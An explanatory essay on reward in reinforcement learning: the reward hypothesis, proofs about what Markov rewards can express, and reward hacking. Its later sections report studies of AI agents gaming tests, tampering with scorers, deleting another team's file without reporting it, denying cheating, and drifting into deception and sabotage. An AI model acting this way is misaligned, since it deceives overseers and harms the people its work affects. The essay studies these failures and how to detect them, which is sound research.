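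The argument that reinforcement learning can give language models new abilities depends on better rewards. Clay and colleagues took one AIME problem that a model solved 3.9 per cent of the time. Training with a pass-or-fail reward raised this to 10.2 per cent. They also tried having another language model give partial credit for each of five steps towards the solution, the method Skinner used to teach his pigeon to bowl. This raised the success rate to 92.2 per cent, and the model combined steps into solutions that differed from the one the researchers had in mind. This result shows that the limit comes partly from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. It is weaker evidence that training can create abilities a model lacked entirely, because the model could already sometimes solve the problem, the researchers trained and tested on that same problem, and they had to know the solution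 to define the five steps. When they first suppressed the correct answer through supervised training, partial credit raised the average reward, but the model never solved the problem.

### Learning from people or from experience

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton argued that AI should learn mainly from the results of its own actions, because human text cannot contain discoveries that people have not made. They also objected to rewards based on human judgement, because a person who rates a cake recipe without baking it rewards what looks good. They preferred rewards based on how the cake turns out. They imagined agents that learn over months or years, such as a health assistant whose rewards depend on a user's sleep and heart rate.

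In his interview with Communications of the ACM, Sutton said that language models try to mimic humans, have no goals of their own, and cannot tell true from false except by what people have told them. He also objected that deep learning systems stop learning after training, whereas he thinks learning should continue.

R1-Zero gives his side some support. Running code against tests gives information that no human text contained. Human examples may even have hurt performance. A version that DeepSeek first trained on a small set of readable, human-style solutions scored 59.0 per cent on the AIME. Reward training raised this to 74.0 per cent, still below the 77.9 per cent that R1-Zero reached without the examples. The gap is small and later stages closed it, so this is only weak evidence. AlphaGo Zero is the stronger precedent, since it surpassed a program that had learned from human games.

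Critics think Silver and Sutton generalise too readily from games. In *Entry #3*, a post on a personal blog, Sans accuses them of relying on speculative, humanlike descriptions of machines and ignoring serious difficulties, but the post offers only argument and no new evidence. The measurements above give better grounds for objecting. Every model in them owed its first successes to human text, and the Qwen model that never produced the required line learned nothing, however many attempts it made. Automatic checks also exist for only some tasks. DeepSeek reports that it could not build a reliable reward for writing, and used human examples and a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning instead.

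Turing's limit applies to rewards, but an agent also learns from what it observes. Dreamer, for instance, learned a model of its world by predicting what would happen next. Sutton told the same interviewer that he counts such models as part of reinforcement learning. If the health assistant received a one-bit reward each night, it would get only 365 bits a year from rewards. But if it also predicted every heartbeat, it would have about 100,000 chances a day to correct itself, so it could learn a great deal between one reward and the next.

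## Checking whether the reward expresses the goal

Silver and Sutton imagined a health assistant rewarded according to its user's sleep and heart rate. Both are signs of health, but a sedative could improve them without making the user healthier. Before trusting such a reward, a builder needs to check separately whether any single number could express the goal, whether the chosen number does, and whether the trained system will come to pursue that number for its own sake.

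### Can one number express every goal?

In 2004 Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that any goal or purpose can usefully be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) that if the hypothesis is true, and intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, as John McCarthy held, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

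Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argued in *Reward is enough* that an agent can develop many abilities by learning to maximise a single reward. A squirrel that acts only to avoid hunger must still recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about where they are. AlphaZero learned openings, tactics and endgames from a single reward for winning. Silver and colleagues expect many different rewards to produce similar abilities if the environment is rich enough. This could be true even if the reward hypothesis is false. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles might become highly intelligent although no reward could express what its builder wanted.

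Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that most real tasks have several conflicting objectives, and that a weighted sum cannot represent every sensible trade-off between them. Suppose a driverless taxi has three driving styles. The fast style scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, the careful style scores 0 and 10, and the balanced style scores 4 for each. With a weight of w on speed and 1 − w on safety, the three styles earn 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two always earns at least 5, so no choice of weights makes the balanced style best.

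Weighted sums fail here, but a single number can still work. If the builder multiplies the two scores, the styles earn 0, 0 and 16, and the balanced one wins. The agent then has to keep both running totals in its state, because the product depends on the whole trip.

A strict priority is harder to express. If any extra risk of a crash must outweigh any time saved, no finite penalty is large enough. With a penalty worth a million minutes, the taxi would still accept an extra crash risk of one in 200,000 to save ten minutes.

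Vamplew and colleagues also base an argument on biology. Animals have many drives, and they value food more when hungry and water more when thirsty. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) replies that this alone does not refute the hypothesis, because hunger and thirst can be part of the state. It argues that the real difficulty is that some drives set a minimum to reach instead of a quantity to maximise.

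Vamplew and colleagues also object on safety grounds. Silver and colleagues imagine the pebble collector learning to quarry stone, persuade people to help and found a company. Vamplew and colleagues think this closely resembles the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all resources to make paperclips. They recommend separate rewards for separate objectives, so that people can inspect the trade-offs and change them. Separate rewards would make mistakes easier to find, but someone would still have to specify each objective correctly and decide how to weigh it against the others.

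### An impossible task with two rooms

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that no Markov reward can express some simple tasks. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In an everyday version of their example, a cleaning robot alternates between a kitchen and a bathroom and has a red cloth and a blue one. Its builder wants a different cloth used in each room but does not mind which goes where, so two policies are acceptable: red in the kitchen and blue in the bathroom, or the reverse.

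Suppose some reward made both of these policies optimal from either room.

1. One policy uses red in the kitchen and the other uses blue there. Both are optimal, so red and blue must both be optimal actions in the kitchen.
2. By the same argument, red and blue must both be optimal actions in the bathroom.
3. Any policy that takes an optimal action in every state is optimal. Using red in both rooms is therefore optimal, and so is using blue in both.

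No Markov reward can make the acceptable policies optimal without making the unacceptable ones optimal too.

Requiring only that both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones doesn't help. The robot alternates between the kitchen and the bathroom whatever it does, so its return is the sum of a kitchen part and a bathroom part. Between them, the two acceptable policies use each cloth once in each room, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Both pairs therefore have the same combined return, so the acceptable policies can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones.

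Abel and colleagues also tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, rewards could express some of the sets but not all. Tasks that rewards cannot express therefore also occur outside contrived examples, although a random set of policies is not much like a goal a person would have.

Memory solves the robot's problem. If the state includes the last cloth the robot used, the builder can give a reward of 1 whenever the next cloth is different. The robot can then choose any cloth first, and that choice determines every later one. But a reward that depends on the agent's whole history is much harder to learn from, because whole histories never repeat.

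Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, leaves the state alone and uses two rewards, each with a minimum. In the robot's case, one reward is +1 for each use of the blue cloth and the other is −1. A policy is acceptable if its expected return is at least 2 on the first reward and at least −8 on the second, so the discounted number of blue uses must lie between 2 and 8. With γ = 0.9 and a start in the kitchen, kitchen visits add up to 5.26 and bathroom visits to 4.74:

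| Kitchen | Bathroom | Discounted uses of blue | Meets both minimums? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | 4.74 | Yes |
| Blue | Red | 5.26 | Yes |
| Red | Red | 0 | No |
| Blue | Blue | 10 | No |

Miura proves that enough rewards with minimums can pick out any set of deterministic policies, provided no acceptable policy leads to exactly the same behaviour as an unacceptable one. Policies that choose at random can still meet the minimums without being acceptable. A robot that picks a cloth by coin toss in each room averages 5 uses of blue and passes, although it often uses the same cloth twice in a row. Its average use of each cloth in each room is midway between those of the two acceptable policies, so no further minimum on an average could exclude it without excluding one of them.

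### The conditions under which the hypothesis holds

Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward can represent an agent's preferences if and only if those preferences meet five conditions. The preferences are over whole histories of observations and actions, and the discount factor can vary from step to step. They also formalised the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean.

Four of these are von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for expected utility. They would be enough if the reward could depend on the whole history, because the reward for each step could be the change in utility it brings. The fifth, which makes a Markov reward possible, requires that putting the same first step before two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed number from 0 to 1.

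The cleaning robot's task breaks the fifth condition. In the bathroom, blue is better after red in the kitchen, and red is better after blue. Changing the first step therefore reverses the preference, which multiplying by a number from 0 to 1 cannot do.

A limit on an average breaks one of the older conditions, that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble must not change which one is preferred. Suppose a taxi should earn as much as possible while using at most 10 units of energy a day on average. Plan A earns 6 and uses 8, while plan B earns 10 and uses 12, so only A is allowed. Now suppose that on half of all days, chosen at random, the taxi stands idle, earning nothing and using 4. Plan A then earns 3 and uses 6 on average, while plan B earns 5 and uses 8. Both plans are now allowed, and B is better because it earns more.

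*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the hypothesis rules out goals that nobody can weigh against each other, such as justice and mercy on some accounts. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a single Markov reward cannot express most multi-objective or risk-sensitive tasks.

The hypothesis is too strong as a claim about all goals. A defender can reply that preferences which break the conditions are not coherent goals. This is plausible for circular preferences, but not for a limit on average energy use, which is an ordinary instruction. The hypothesis is still a good working assumption for many tasks, especially since a builder can often fix a failure by adding information to the state.

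### When the written reward misses the goal

Even if a suitable reward exists, the builder may write down a different one. Abel and colleagues show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so a reward that is right in testing may be wrong elsewhere. The builder can't detect the error from the number alone, because the standard theory does not give a reward of 7, for example, any meaning (*The syntax and semantics of goals*, 2026).

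Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in *Science* in 1960 that if people use a machine they cannot easily interrupt, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He discussed Samuel's checkers program and worried that a machine that learned from war games in a similar way could win on points while sacrificing everything its own side cared about.

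In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. Human players try to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, yet its average score was about 20 per cent higher than human players'.

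The reward gave the agent no reason to race. Suppose a full race takes 100 seconds and passes 20 targets, while a loop past three targets takes 10 seconds. At one point per target, racing earns 20 points and circling for the same time earns 30. The learning worked as it should, and better learning would only have made the agent circle sooner. Minsky's worry about drifting values was different because it concerned a machine whose predictions no longer matched real rewards.

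In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy trace many such errors to rewards that mix what people want with their beliefs about how to get it. Hitting targets usually goes with racing well, so it looks reasonable to reward, but the reward fails once an agent finds a way to hit targets without racing. RLHF carries a similar risk, because a reward model trained on people's choices rewards answers that people approve of, including wrong answers that look right.

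### How often current models cheat

Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking or specification gaming. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

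Gray Swan gives results on this test for 20 models. These are some of the rates, including figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
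| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each rate is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that cheats in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the others scores 0.8 per cent. The gap between the top two models therefore means little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance in a few runs.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and that most of them would not admit it when asked.

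Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 runs. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Some looked up published solutions, and others took the answer from the testing equipment. The strictest instructions listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under one of the anti-cheating prompts than without it.

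### What the rates leave open

The measured rate of cheating depends on the tasks and on how closely someone checks for it. Kouremetis notes that earlier audits of Cybench, a widely used set of cybersecurity tasks, found cheating in 0.3 per cent of all logs and 3.4 per cent of successful runs. In the new study, 37.1 per cent of successful runs under ordinary instructions involved cheating.

The rate of cheating also depends on what an agent has just seen. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. When the agents heard that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated before seeing anyone else's work, compared with 94 per cent of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat. On a new problem, with no record of earlier work, 70 per cent of agents who had seen an accepted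 cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents who had seen an empty record. The agents' surroundings caused these large changes without any further training.

Such rates cannot show why a model cheats. Its training may have rewarded cheating, or it may have learned to cheat from human text. It may also have interpreted its instructions as allowing cheating, or been unable to do the task honestly. Two companies' models differ in all these respects, so comparing them can't identify the cause. A better experiment would train two copies of one model, changing only the reward, and give both the same test. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, presents cheating on minor tasks as a warning about important ones. That may well be right, but testing it requires high-stakes tasks too.

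A builder can detect a faulty reward without knowing the cause. The sign is a measured score that keeps rising while an independent check does not. Suppose a coding model earns its reward by passing tests it can see, and the builder occasionally runs hidden tests on the same programs:

| Stage of training | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 38% |
| Middle | 60% | 55% |
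| Late | 85% | 52% |

Up to the middle stage, training with this reward improves the programs the model writes. After that, the model gets better only at passing the visible tests, and the builder should stop training or change the reward. The check works only while the hidden tests stay out of training. If the builder adds them to the reward, or keeps choosing whichever version does best on them, they become another target and the builder needs a new check. Auditing the runs one by one, as Kouremetis did, is slower but can uncover kinds of cheating that nobody thought to test for.

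### Reward as a training signal and reward as an aim

Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that a model trained with reward need not end up with reward as its goal, even if it cheats for points. In a policy gradient method, the network need not receive the reward as an input. The training program uses the reward only to make the network's latest output more or less likely, whatever led the network to produce it.

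Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses reward over the task it was rewarded for. An agent trained with rewards for eating pizza, for example, would have to prefer reward without pizza to pizza without reward. In a follow-up to the essay, Turner argues that nearly all the cheating seen so far is specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to pass, such as writing the expected answers into a program. A model seeking reward for its own sake would go further, for example by altering the program that computes the reward.

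The essay covers only policy gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response, cites the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. In the Low and High example, one possible action altered the agent's reward program and was worth far more than climbing. A policy gradient learner that has never tried this action gets no reinforcement for it, but a planner that picks the action with the highest predicted reward would choose it at once if its predictions covered the reward program. AlphaZero plans this way, but only within the rules of a game, which allow no such action.

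Both sides are right about the kind of agent they have in mind. Language models don't fit either description neatly, because they are trained with policy gradients but can also reason in words about an action's consequences. Turner has since withdrawn one of the essay's arguments, that a system could not learn to seek reward because it would not know about reward early in training. A language model has read about reward before its reward training begins. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it by itself.

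As evidence, Turner cites a 2024 Anthropic experiment in which a model trained on milder forms of gaming had the chance to change its own reward function. By Turner's count, it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This counts against the idea that such training automatically produces a system whose goal is reward. It is weaker evidence about motives, since a model could have that goal and still overlook the opportunity or expect the change to fail.

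Vaid's experiments also bear on this question, although they were not designed to test it. An agent that cared only about having its work accepted should copy cheats labelled as accepted and avoid those labelled as rejected. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, but most also copied one labelled as rejected. The label affected how often agents cheated, but much of the cheating looks more like imitation than a calculated attempt to get work accepted.

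In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported giving a model information about ways to cheat and then training it on coding tasks where cheating earned reward. The model learned to cheat, and also became more likely to deceive and to sabotage work in unrelated tests. When the researchers instead told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but showed much less deception and sabotage. The same rewarded act had different effects depending on how the instructions described it. This supports Turner's view that one cannot infer a system's aims from its reward, but it is not reassuring, because the wider effects were harmful. According to InternetUA, an Anthropic study of August 2026 also found that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

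A model's written reasoning cannot establish what its goal is. As Turner points out, "to get higher reward" may be loose wording for doing well, a phrase copied from human writing about AI, or a step towards some other goal. Adams and Dickinson tested whether rats pressed a lever for the sake of sugar pellets by making the pellets unattractive and watching whether the rats still pressed it. The equivalent test for a language model is to offer it a choice between finishing the task and raising the recorded reward. Turner would accept that a system seeks reward if it chose the reward more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks and tried to influence the reward signal itself, without having been told or specially trained to maximise it.
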